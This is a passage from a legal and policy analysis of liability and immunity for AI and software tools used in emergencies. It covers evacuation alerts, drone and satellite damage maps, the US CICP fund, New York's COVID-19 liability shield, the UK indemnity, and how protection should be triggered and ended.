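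The alert went county-wide because of a fault in the alerting software. Staff had targeted the right area, but the polygon marking it never reached the federal channel, according to the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia's *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025). Genasys, whose software it was, blamed a network disruption. The software also failed to warn staff that the polygon was missing and that the message would go to the whole county. Staff cancelled the alert within 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a corrected message 20 minutes later. Some phones kept receiving old alerts for days, which the report attributed to separate problems such as network overload.

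AI appears to have played no part in the error. Neither the county's letter nor the congressional findings mention AI, and even if the zoning algorithm counts as AI, the zone was correct. Genasys could not reproduce the error, so the explanation rests largely on the company's own account. The county's after-action review did not examine the error; an official told KNX News that it covered only the Palisades and Eaton fires.

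Genasys has since added a message that warns staff when an alert is about to go to the whole county. This safeguard would probably have been cheap to add beforehand, so a court could easily find its absence negligent. Finding a plaintiff would be harder, because most recipients had a fright and lost a few minutes. Garcia's office warned in an earlier letter that people might ignore future alerts, but someone who stays home during the next fire because of this false alarm would have great difficulty suing over it.

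### Climate RADAR

Many people who receive a correct warning do nothing, at least at first. Climate RADAR, a system developed by Geunsik Lim of Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, is meant to prompt them to act. It calculates a risk score for each area from measures of the hazard, the people exposed, their vulnerability and their behaviour. A language model then writes advice for individual residents, volunteers or officials. If the uncertainty or possible harm is too great, the system passes the decision to a person.

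Lim tested it in three settings but combined two of them for the main result.

| Setting | What happened | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Replays of past floods and heatwaves, and a test of plain text alerts | 42% of people who received a plain alert took the recommended step within 20 minutes |
| User study | 52 people, including older people and migrants, responded to warnings | Mental workload fell from 58.7 to 41.2 on a 100-point scale |
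| Pilot in one municipality | Staff and volunteers used the system | 26% fewer duplicate volunteer assignments |
| Pilot and user study combined | Comparison with existing methods | Share taking protective action rose from 41.9% to 79.4%, and the delay fell from 20.3 to 11.7 minutes |

The last row is promising, but it's unclear how much of the gain came from the pilot. Neither percentage matches a whole number of people out of 52, so the figures must include other people or repeated trials. Lim also defines prompt action as within 20 minutes in one place and within 15 in another. Study participants also don't have to decide whether to abandon their own homes in a real flood.

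At first, 63% of older people acted on the system's advice, compared with 78% of people overall. Simpler wording, pictures and step-by-step directions to shelters raised the share of older people who did so to 75%, compared with 80% overall.

Personal advice may also create new legal duties, much as accepting a dispatch can for a public ambulance service in Montana. A county that sounds a siren makes no promise to any particular resident. But if its system tells one resident that her street is safe and she stays, her family can argue more strongly that the county owed her a duty of care and that she relied on its advice.

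### False alarms and missed warnings

An evacuation order trades the expense of leaving against the risk of deaths. Suppose an order costs each of the 10,000 residents of a hypothetical zone $300 in lost wages, fuel and hotel bills, or $3 million in total. If a fire reaches the zone without an order, 20 people die whom an order would have saved, and a jury would value their lives at $1 million each, or $20 million in total. An order is worthwhile when the chance that the fire will arrive is above 3/20, or 15%. A county that follows this rule will sometimes evacuate the zone on a 16% chance, and in about five out of six such cases the fire will not come.

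Suppose that 100 fires start near the zone over the years and 10 of them reach it. The county can set its forecasting tool to recommend an evacuation order readily or only when the danger looks nearly certain.

| Setting | Orders | Fires caught | False alarms | Fires missed | Cost of orders and deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 | 9 | 31 | 1 | $120m + $20m = $140m |
| Middle | 20 | 7 | 13 | 3 | $60m + $60m = $120m |
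| Reluctant | 8 | 5 | 3 | 5 | $24m + $100m = $124m |

The middle setting costs the public least, even though 13 of its 20 orders are false alarms. A developer that paid for deaths but not for wasted evacuations would choose the cautious setting, while an official blamed mainly for false alarms would choose the reluctant one. A former New York emergency director told ProPublica that officials are reluctant to send warnings, and that colleagues had lost their jobs after disasters they warned of fizzled out. In July 2025, officials in Kerr County, Texas, sent no alert over the federal system to warn people of the floodwater coming down the Guadalupe River.

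False alarms rarely lead to lawsuits. A $300 loss is too small to justify hiring a lawyer, and a class action would probably fail because American courts mostly reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. Someone hurt in a crash while evacuating is more likely to sue, but would have to show that the order was careless. An order given on a 16% chance of fire was sensible even though the fire never came.

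The families of people who were never warned have much larger claims, but these are harder to prove. They must show that a properly working system would have sent a warning, that the warning would have arrived in time, and that their relative would have seen it, left and survived. In an ordinary negligence case, each of these has to be more likely than not.

Lim's figures show how requiring families to prove that an alert would probably have saved their relative can defeat good claims. Suppose 100 people die in a zone that got no alert, and a plain alert would have led 42 of them to leave in time. No family could show from that figure alone that its relative was probably one of the 42, so all 100 could lose, although the missing alert caused 42 deaths. If the county used a system that normally gets 79% of people to leave, every family could say that its relative would probably have lived.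 Families can therefore prove more easily that a missing alert caused a death when the warning system is usually more effective.

### The missing warnings in west Altadena

A lawsuit over the Eaton fire raises several of these problems. The fire started at about 6:30 p.m. on 7 January 2025, and 19 people died in Altadena, all but one of them west of Lake Avenue. Residents west of the avenue received no evacuation warning until around 3:30 a.m., at least six hours after their neighbours to the east began to get alerts, according to Jarvie and Castleman in *She died in the Eaton fire*.

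The family of one victim, 54-year-old Stacey Darden, sued Genasys late in 2025, claiming that its predefined zones were defective, partly because they did not account for elderly and sick people who need longer to leave. The suit also blames the utility Southern California Edison for starting the fire. The family says that the evacuation order for her neighbourhood reached her phone at 5:43 a.m., more than two hours after her last known phone activity, and that she and her sister had been following the news for evacuation zones all night. Following the news helps the family argue causation, because it suggests that she would have acted on a warning.

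Genasys denies wrongdoing and says its system was working. The review the county commissioned blamed mostly human error and found that only a handful of staff had training on the new software. One official sent every alert for three fires that night and had never used the software in an emergency, according to Firehouse's *Did L.A. County's New Emergency Alert System Hurt Response?*. If the jury decides that the county's poor preparation caused the delay, the claim against the developer fails. If it decides that the zones themselves delayed the order, the case could become an early test of liability for an algorithm's part in an evacuation.

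An immunity that covers both sending and failing to send an alert, as New York's does, treats these errors alike. A legislature could instead protect only people who send a warning in good faith. Potential plaintiffs would lose very little, since false alarms seldom produce claims, and the protection might reassure officials who hesitate to send a warning. It would not help a developer whose tool recommended no warning, and families like the Dardens could still sue. The drawback is that residents may stop evacuating if their county sends too many warnings.

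### Drone and satellite maps of damage

After a disaster, image-recognition software can sort damaged buildings from intact ones far faster than people can. Drone teams at recent disasters delivered 47 to 369 gigabytes of pictures a day, more than specialists on the scene could interpret. CLARKE, a Texas A&M University system, compares drone pictures with existing building outlines and gives each building a damage level. It assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, according to *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025; sUAS are small drones).

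In practice, analysis was rarely the slow part. *Challenges and Research Directions* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) reports that pictures took about a day to reach the researchers, mostly because of weak wireless connections. In one case, the field team shrank a picture of Dekle Beach, Florida, to send it sooner. When the researchers later ran CLARKE on the full-size version, 82.6% of the buildings got a different label. They had already judged the first results invalid and had not sent them out. In another comparison, misaligned building outlines changed 39.1% of the labels. These figures measure disagreement between two runs of the same model, not how often either was wrong, but a map that unstable can't safely direct a rescue team without a person checking it.

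CLARKE scored 0.554 out of 1 in tests on four disasters that were not in its training data, compared with 0.175 for random labels. The score accounts for both missed damage and false alarms, and gives equal weight to five categories.

The newest results look better than they are. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment from the CURSE'26 Exercise* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes a May 2026 exercise in which drone teams in Florida and Missouri used an updated CLARKE. It took an average of 3.5 minutes per flight and labelled 83.4% of buildings correctly, which Manzini and colleagues consider mature performance. But only 31 of the 320 buildings were damaged, so a program that called every building undamaged would have been right about 90% of the time. Manzini and colleagues also describe exercises as weak tests of how well a model recognises real disaster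 damage.

CLARKE performed poorly on roads, marking 35.3% of the road length as damaged when only about 5% was. Shadows, dark tar and road lines that ran slightly off-centre all caused errors, and on one flight CLARKE labelled nearly 80% of the roads as totally damaged. A rescue team relying on this map might take a long detour around a clear road or conclude that it could not reach a street. The researchers decided that the road tool was not ready for use.

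Ground inspections test satellite damage maps more strictly than human judgments of similar images do. After a tornado hit Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in March 2023, Microsoft trained a model for that event in under two hours per scene. Robinson, Nsutezo and colleagues (2023) report in *Rapid building damage assessment workflow* that 96% of the buildings the model flagged were damaged, as judged by people looking at the same kind of image. Against American Red Cross inspections at 830 points, 86% of the flagged buildings had major damage or worse, and the model flagged 80% of all such buildings. The stricter definition of damage may explain some of the gap, but some damage is invisible from above.

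The accuracy of AI damage mapping can vary a lot between nearby places. *HASTE* (2026), which describes Microsoft's current mapping platform, estimates from independent samples that the platform caught 96% of damaged buildings in the Jamaican town of Black River but only 86% in Montego Bay. Of the buildings it flagged, 82% were actually damaged in Black River and 71% in Montego Bay. A good result in one town is therefore limited evidence for the next. *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (2026) reports that models can also invent damage, an error a rescue agency could trigger just by telling a model where a disaster happened.

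After an earthquake struck Myanmar on 28 March 2025, cloud at first blocked the satellite view of Mandalay. Microsoft received usable pictures about a day after the earthquake, according to the timings in ABC News' *AI and satellites help aid workers respond to Myanmar earthquake damage*. Its staff then built a model for the city to map the damage. The model found 515 buildings with 80% to 100% damage and another 1,524 with 20% to 80%, according to Newsday. Microsoft said the map "should serve as a preliminary guide". No published comparison shows whether rescuers who used it reached survivors sooner.

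Emergency managers may not give such warnings much weight. When the CLARKE team trained 91 disaster practitioners, only one question concerned how the model had been evaluated. Most wanted to know whether its results would fit into their existing systems. Manzini and colleagues warn that supplying results without expert checks may amount to negligent misrepresentation, or carelessly giving people false information they then rely on. They think developers could be liable because managers form expectations about accuracy that nobody has corrected.

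That is a good reason to keep ordinary liability for the developer's testing and warnings. Developers can test mapping tools on images from past storms, so testing takes no emergency time in the earlier formula for weighing speed against testing. The deployer has a stronger excuse for using a rough map while roads are still blocked, because the alternative may be a day without any map.

The likely plaintiff is the family of someone trapped in a building that the map marked as intact. The family could easily prove the error by comparing the map with the ruins. They would still have to show that a rescue team was free, that it would have gone to that address if the map had been correct, and that the person would have been alive when it arrived.

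## Who pays the injured, and when an emergency ends

If the law protects everyone who built, bought or followed a tool that erred, the injured person bears the loss unless the state pays. During COVID-19, the United States offered people injured by emergency medical products a federal fund instead of a lawsuit. New York protected its hospitals and nursing homes from liability but set up no fund. The United Kingdom left patients free to sue and promised to cover the damages.

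### The American fund

The Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) pays people injured by products that the PREP Act covers. While a PREP Act declaration is in force, the CICP is the only remedy for those injuries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2023).

The fund's terms are strict. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, people must apply within a year of receiving or using the product and supply medical records showing that it directly caused a serious injury or death. The fund pays medical bills that nobody else covers, lost earnings and a death benefit, but nothing for pain and suffering.

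HRSA, the federal health agency that runs the fund, reports the results up to 1 June 2026 in its *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

| COVID-19 claims | Number |
|---|---|
| Filed | 14,152 |
| Awaiting a decision | 6,745 |
| Denied, applicant did not send the requested records | 2,944 |
| Denied, applicant missed the one-year deadline | 2,633 |
| Denied, proof fell short or there was no covered injury | 1,457 |
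| Denied, product not covered or not specified | 264 |
| Found eligible | 109 |
| Paid so far | 60 |

Only about 1.5% of decided claims succeeded. Many of the others were probably weak, because 78% of all claims concern vaccines given to hundreds of millions of people, some of whom would have fallen ill anyway. But about three quarters of the denials were for missing records or a missed deadline. Of the roughly 1,570 claims decided on the medical evidence, 7% succeeded.

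The fund is also slow. By February 2023, three years after the declaration took effect, it had not paid any COVID-19 claims. Some awards are small because the fund covers only what insurance leaves unpaid. HRSA (2025) lists an award of $30.93 to a person who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a 2009 swine flu vaccine.

This fund is poorly suited to AI errors. The family of the man whose failing lungs an authorized tool did not flag might not learn within a year that software had been monitoring him. If they did, they would have to show that using the tool directly caused his death, even though the virus killed him and the tool only failed to warn anyone. A court hearing an ordinary negligence claim can treat a missed warning as a cause if the warning would probably have saved the patient. The fund's wording seems to make that difficult, so the family could lose its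 right to sue and receive nothing from the fund.

The US health department planned to propose a partial remedy for COVID-19 products in November 2026. According to CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*, it would publish a table of injuries and presume that a covered product caused them if they began within a set time. This approach suits vaccines because a few of their side effects are distinctive. It suits software less well, because a patient whom software overlooked dies of the same illness as any other patient.

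A state fund for emergency software could use a different presumption and pay whenever the log records a low ranking and the crew later found the caller in serious danger. Some of those callers would have died anyway, so the fund could pay only part of each loss. In the earlier example of a missing evacuation alert, 42 of the 100 people who died would have left in time with an alert, but no family could prove that its relative was one of them. A fund could pay each family 42% of its loss. At $1 million a death, each family would receive $420,000, and the total of $42 million would match the harm the missing alert caused.

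### New York's shield and its repeal

In March 2020 Governor Andrew Cuomo issued an executive order protecting New York's health workers from claims of ordinary negligence. In early April the legislature extended this protection to hospitals, nursing homes, and their administrators and executives through the Emergency or Disaster Treatment Protection Act, part of a budget bill. *Ruth v Elderwood at Amherst*, a 2022 ruling by the New York Appellate Division, sets out the Act's three conditions for protection. The care had to comply with the law or an emergency rule, the response to the outbreak had to have affected the care, and the provider had to have acted in good faith. The Act did not protect against claims of gross negligence or reckless misconduct.

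The original Act covered the care of anyone who came to a hospital or doctor during the emergency, with or without COVID-19. The legislature narrowed it in August 2020 and repealed it on 6 April 2021. The repeal's sponsors blamed nursing home managers, not nurses. They wrote that the managers' negligence had occurred "at an extraordinary degree", that thousands of residents had died, and that nobody had been held accountable. The later finding that protected nursing homes cut staff hours gives their complaint some support.

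Lucia Consiglio died of COVID-19 after nursing homes cared for her in March and April 2020. Her estate sued a week after the repeal and argued that the immunity no longer applied. The appeals court disagreed in *Ruth*. Applying the repeal retroactively would have made the homes liable for conduct that the law protected at the time, and New York courts presume that a legislature does not intend this unless it clearly indicates otherwise. The sponsors had written of holding facilities accountable for harm "incurred", but that could mean past or future harm. The legislature had expressly made the original Act retroactive to 7 March 2020, so it knew how to write a retroactive law.

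By February 2024 all four of the state's regional appeals courts had upheld the immunity for the period before the repeal, according to the law firm Lewis Brisbois' *Appellate Division, First Department Joins Second, Third, and Fourth Departments* (2024). A trial judge then followed them in the New York Supreme Court's *Bologna v Carmel Richmond Nursing Home, Inc*, pending a ruling from the state's highest court. (In New York, the Supreme Court is a trial court.)

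Families can still allege gross negligence, but few succeed. Joanne Leider died in May 2020, and her son sued her nursing home in 2022, saying it had failed to isolate and test residents. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the case before trial, relying on a nurse's statement, the home's policies and 485 pages of medical records (*Lieder v Isabella Geriatric Ctr., Inc*, New York Supreme Court, 2026). The judge wrote that gross negligence requires conduct that "smacks of intentional wrongdoing". That July an appeals court threw out a similar claim, according to Mealey's *N.Y. Panel Reverses Ruling Denying Dismissal Of COVID-19 Gross Negligence Claim* (2026).

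Other families have got further. *Court Nixes NY Nursing Home's Win In COVID Immunity Suit* (Ferrarin, 2025) describes an appeals court ruling that it was too early to declare a Bronx home immune without more evidence. In 2024 another appeals court let a suit against a Staten Island home go ahead because the suit alleged broader failures in infection control, according to the trade publication McKnight's. Nearly six years after the first deaths, New York's homes were still paying lawyers and families were still waiting. At least 38 states adopted COVID-19 liability shields, and New York was the first to repeal one, McKnight's reports.

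A state that copied the New York Act for AI would have to decide which date counts. The Act protected acts and omissions after the emergency began. The flood tool's developer skipped its disaster tests long before the rain, so the family could argue that this omission fell outside the protected period. The developer would reply that it was still omitting the tests on the night of the flood. A statute should settle this in advance by protecting decisions made during the emergency but not failures to test beforehand. It should also specify what happens to pending claims if the legislature later repeals or narrows the protection.

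### Koch's narrower shield

New York's Act protected far more than rationing decisions. The week it passed, Koch, Persad and Epstein argued in *Pandemic Guidelines, Not Changed Malpractice Rules, Are the Right Response to COVID-19* that states should ease doctors' uncertainty by activating and publicising existing state plans. New York had written ventilator allocation guidelines in 2015, and doctors could cite them in their defence without any change to malpractice law.

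Valerie Gutmann Koch, a law professor, does accept some immunity. In *How States are Protecting Health Care Providers from Legal Liability*, she says that it may be necessary when resources such as ventilators run short and the state activates its crisis standards of care. A declared emergency alone would therefore not protect a hospital with spare beds, or a crowded hospital in a state that had not activated those standards.

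Koch and Hoffmann (2021), in *Reciprocity and Liability Protections during the Covid‐19 Pandemic*, concede that no robust research shows that liability protection changes what physicians do. They defend limited protection as a matter of reciprocity, arguing that clinicians who follow a crisis plan take on burdens for everyone else's sake, so the public owes them something in return.

Reciprocity is a better argument for protecting the call-taker than the claim that she would otherwise refuse to use the tool, because she works through a terrible night under a ranking system that somebody else chose. It is a weak argument for protecting the developer, which sold a licence at an agreed price and took no part in the rescue. The argument is less clear for the county, which must answer calls whatever the conditions but is also the party that could have prepared. Under Koch's two conditions, even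 the call-taker would have had no protection, since no state plan told her to follow the tool.

### Britain's indemnity

The UK government also considered immunity for health workers. *Navigating the Uncharted Territory* (Kazarian, 2024) explains that immunity seemed unsuitable because it would have protected staff and the National Health Service even in cases of severe misconduct. American liability shields usually exclude gross negligence, so this objection applies only to the broadest shields.

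Parliament chose indemnity instead. Section 11 of the Coronavirus Act 2020, *Indemnity for health service activity*, lets the government pay what a person owes for providing negligent NHS care. It covers treating and diagnosing people who may have the virus, as well as ordinary care by someone standing in for a colleague who has moved to COVID-19 work, such as a retired doctor called back to a routine ward. It applies only where no other insurance or indemnity covers the liability.

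NHS Resolution handles claims against the English health service. Its *Clinical Negligence Scheme for Coronavirus* describes automatic cover for providers under their contracts, including private companies and organisations helping with testing. A patient sued in the usual way and had to prove negligence, and the state paid if the claim succeeded.

The scheme has cost far less than people feared. NHS Resolution's *Covid-related claims* cites an estimate of £855 million for claims connected with COVID-19, including £79 million for the new scheme. Kazarian found that the new scheme received 22 claims in 2021/22 and 15 the following year. Across all NHS schemes, 346 of 13,511 claims in 2022/23 (about 2.6%) were connected with COVID-19.

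These figures suggest that letting people sue need not produce a flood of lawsuits after a crisis. They don't show that few patients were harmed, because claims arrive years late, the courts had a backlog and, Kazarian suggests, bereaved families sympathised with the staff. They also can't be compared with the American fund's figures, which are mostly about vaccines.

Under indemnity, as under immunity, a county that never pays has less reason to be careful. The NHS partly avoids this by charging its members according to the claims it expects. A state could likewise charge more to counties that adopt tools without a trial. For developers, the better model is the 1976 swine flu law, under which the federal government handled the claims and could then sue a manufacturer that had been at fault. The flood family would be paid without waiting for any suit between the government and the developer.

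### Who pays an immune defendant's share

Immunity for one defendant changes what the others owe. Suppose a jury values the family's loss at $1 million and puts 50% of the fault on the county, 30% on the developer and 20% on the woman for staying too long. Without immunity, the family would recover $800,000 in total. The table shows what happens if the county is immune.

| Rule | Developer pays | Family receives |
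|---|---|---|
| County immune, developer pays only its own share | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| County immune, its share split between developer and victim in proportion to their fault | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| County immune, developer liable for everything except the victim's share | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| State indemnifies the county | $300,000 | $800,000 |

Only indemnity gives the family its full award without charging the developer for the county's mistake.

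Under some state rules, a small change in an immune party's share of the fault can greatly change what the others pay. In a note on American practice, Nguyen and colleagues report that Illinois spreads an immune party's share over the others in proportion to their fault, while Utah does so only if the immune parties' shares add up to less than 40%. Suppose the woman is blameless and only the county and the developer are at fault. In Utah, the developer would pay the whole $1 million if the jury assigned an immune county 39% of the fault, but $590,000 if it assigned the county 41%.

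Some states do not let jurors assign a share of the fault to an immune party, so the result depends on whom jurors blame instead. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment on blaming AI systems offers a rough guide, because jurors may blame an AI system but, as with an immune county, cannot make it pay. Each participant judged two of four accidents. They first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI system, and then divided it again without the AI system.

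Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system, 40 then gave the victim a noticeably larger share of the blame. Three participants began by assigning 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. Another divided it among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares, which left the victim at 12%. The third raised the victim to 25% and cut the deployer to 30%. In a state that reduces awards by the victim's share of fault, the third participant's change would have lowered the victim's award by 15% of the loss.

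Much of this is simple proportion, though. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for it, the victim still gained unduly in 13 of 95 answers.

In the last round, participants learned two legal rules, one on how the victim's own fault affects the award and one on how defendants share the loss. A calculator applied both and showed who would pay what. For about two thirds of participants, one rule had a threshold, such as denying the victim any money at 50% fault. Only 10 of their 258 answers then crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 from participants who had not been taught a rule with one. The flood victim's family therefore shouldn't expect jurors to raise the developer's share to make up for the county's immunity, even if jurors understand what that immunity costs the family.

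The experiment is an imperfect guide to cases involving an immune county, because jurors may never hear that the county is immune and may judge a public body differently from a piece of software. But it suggests that removing one party from the division of fault can hurt the victim, because some jurors will assign that party's share to her.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend making careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly liable, so that the victim can collect the full award from either. If a legislature adopted this rule and also shielded counties from liability, developers would in effect insure counties against the counties' own mistakes.

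### Protection that outlasts the emergency

The American public health emergency over COVID-19 ended on 11 May 2023, but related legal measures remained in force. Emergency authorizations for medical devices depend on a separate declaration, and the remaining ones expire on 26 December 2026. In December 2024 the health secretary extended the PREP Act declaration for COVID-19 to the end of 2029. If it runs until then, the legal immunity it provides will have lasted almost ten years, including more than six and a half after the emergency ended.

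The British indemnity has also outlasted the crisis. Most of the Coronavirus Act's temporary powers had lapsed by March 2022, but the government kept section 11. According to the Health Foundation, the government said that the indemnity was still needed "to support the recovery from the pandemic" and that ending it would take new legislation. A smaller scheme for care homes that took in infectious patients, described in NHS Resolution's *Coronavirus Temporary Indemnity Scheme*, stopped providing cover on 31 March 2022.

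An indemnity that outlasts the emergency matters much less than an immunity that does, because patients keep their claims and the taxpayer bears the cost. Under the immunity, people injured after the emergency ends lose their claims.

### Whether a staff shortage is an emergency

Many 911 centres and hospitals are short of staff all year. If a shortage counts as an emergency, their liability protection might never end. Kazarian describes how the NHS's problems continued after the pandemic. Its waiting list for planned hospital care grew from 4.43 million people in February 2020 to 7.68 million in July 2023, when the median wait was 14.1 weeks, up from 7.3 weeks in July 2019. She expects this continuing crisis to affect negligence law more than COVID-19 does, but wants it to lead to better care rather than more protection from claims.

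New York's Act did not count shortages of resources and staff as gross negligence, according to AppealMate, a service that summarises court decisions. A home whose manager had left a ward understaffed could therefore cite the understaffing in its defence.

Courts refuse the sudden-emergency defence to people who should have seen the emergency coming. A centre that has been short of call-takers for three years can foresee being short of them next month, so this rule weighs against excusing the centre. The individual call-taker still deserves allowance for the conditions she works in, because she didn't set the staffing level.

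A lasting shortage also weakens the excuse for using an untested tool. Suppose a test takes six months and the shortage will last five years, so testing takes up 10% of the shortage. Under the earlier formula, a tool with an 80% chance of being good and equal stakes is worth using untested only if testing would take up more than 25%, so the centre should test first.

### What should switch protection on and off

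An official declaration is the simplest trigger because a court can look up the date, but it would often come too late. The river in the flood case rose overnight, and a governor might not have signed the declaration until the next morning. Legislators can backdate protection, as New York did by almost four weeks, but backdated protection can't have persuaded anyone to use a tool or answer a call, so the only argument left for it is fairness.

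Declarations are also easy to overuse. Governors issue them to release money, or before a storm arrives, and often for a whole state when only one valley has flooded. Whoever issues a declaration may have little reason to end it, and the PREP Act bars courts from reviewing the health secretary's declarations. Crisis standards of care have the same weakness because they usually depend on the governor. Koch (2020), in *Crisis Standards of Care and State Liability Shields*, notes that most triage protocols are guidance that a governor can trigger during or after the declaration of an emergency.

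A statute could tie liability protection to measured overload, the condition that justifies it. *Practical, Ethical, and Legal Challenges Underlying Crisis Standards of Care* (Hodge, Hanfling and Powell, 2013) describes a scale that planners use for surges in patients, from conventional through contingency to crisis responses. At the contingency stage, hospitals stretch their staff and supplies but still give roughly the usual care. The statute could begin protection only at the crisis stage.

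The agency can influence some measurements, though. Suppose a centre has five call-takers who can each handle 12 calls an hour, or 60 in total, and a busy evening brings 50 an hour. If the county cuts one post, the centre can handle only 48, and callers wait every busy evening. A rule based on waiting times would then give the county protection because it cut the post, while a rule based on incoming calls, say three times the usual number for that hour, would not.

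Call volume is an imperfect test of an emergency. One crash can produce 20 calls, which is why New Orleans has its AI tool answer repeat reports when every call-taker is busy. In the worst disasters the phone network may fail, so the hardest-hit area could record fewer calls than on a quiet day. The statute would need a second test for a sudden loss of phone lines or staff. Protection would also need to last for some hours after the count falls, or two callers could have different legal rights because one rang a minute later.

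A fixed end date keeps protection from continuing unnoticed, as long as officials must give reasons to renew it. But thirty days, for example, is far too long for most floods and far too short for a pandemic. A vendor might also hurry to install its tool before the date, particularly if tools already in use kept their protection, as they do under the SAFETY Act. And an agency that depends on a tool is unlikely to switch it off the day its protection lapses.

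For the flood, call volume would be the best trigger for liability protection. The protection would end after a few days unless the legislature or an independent body extended it. The call-taker would have been protected from the hour the calls tripled, without waiting for the governor to act. The county would have been protected for switching the tool on that night, but not for failing to trial it during the months it held the licence.
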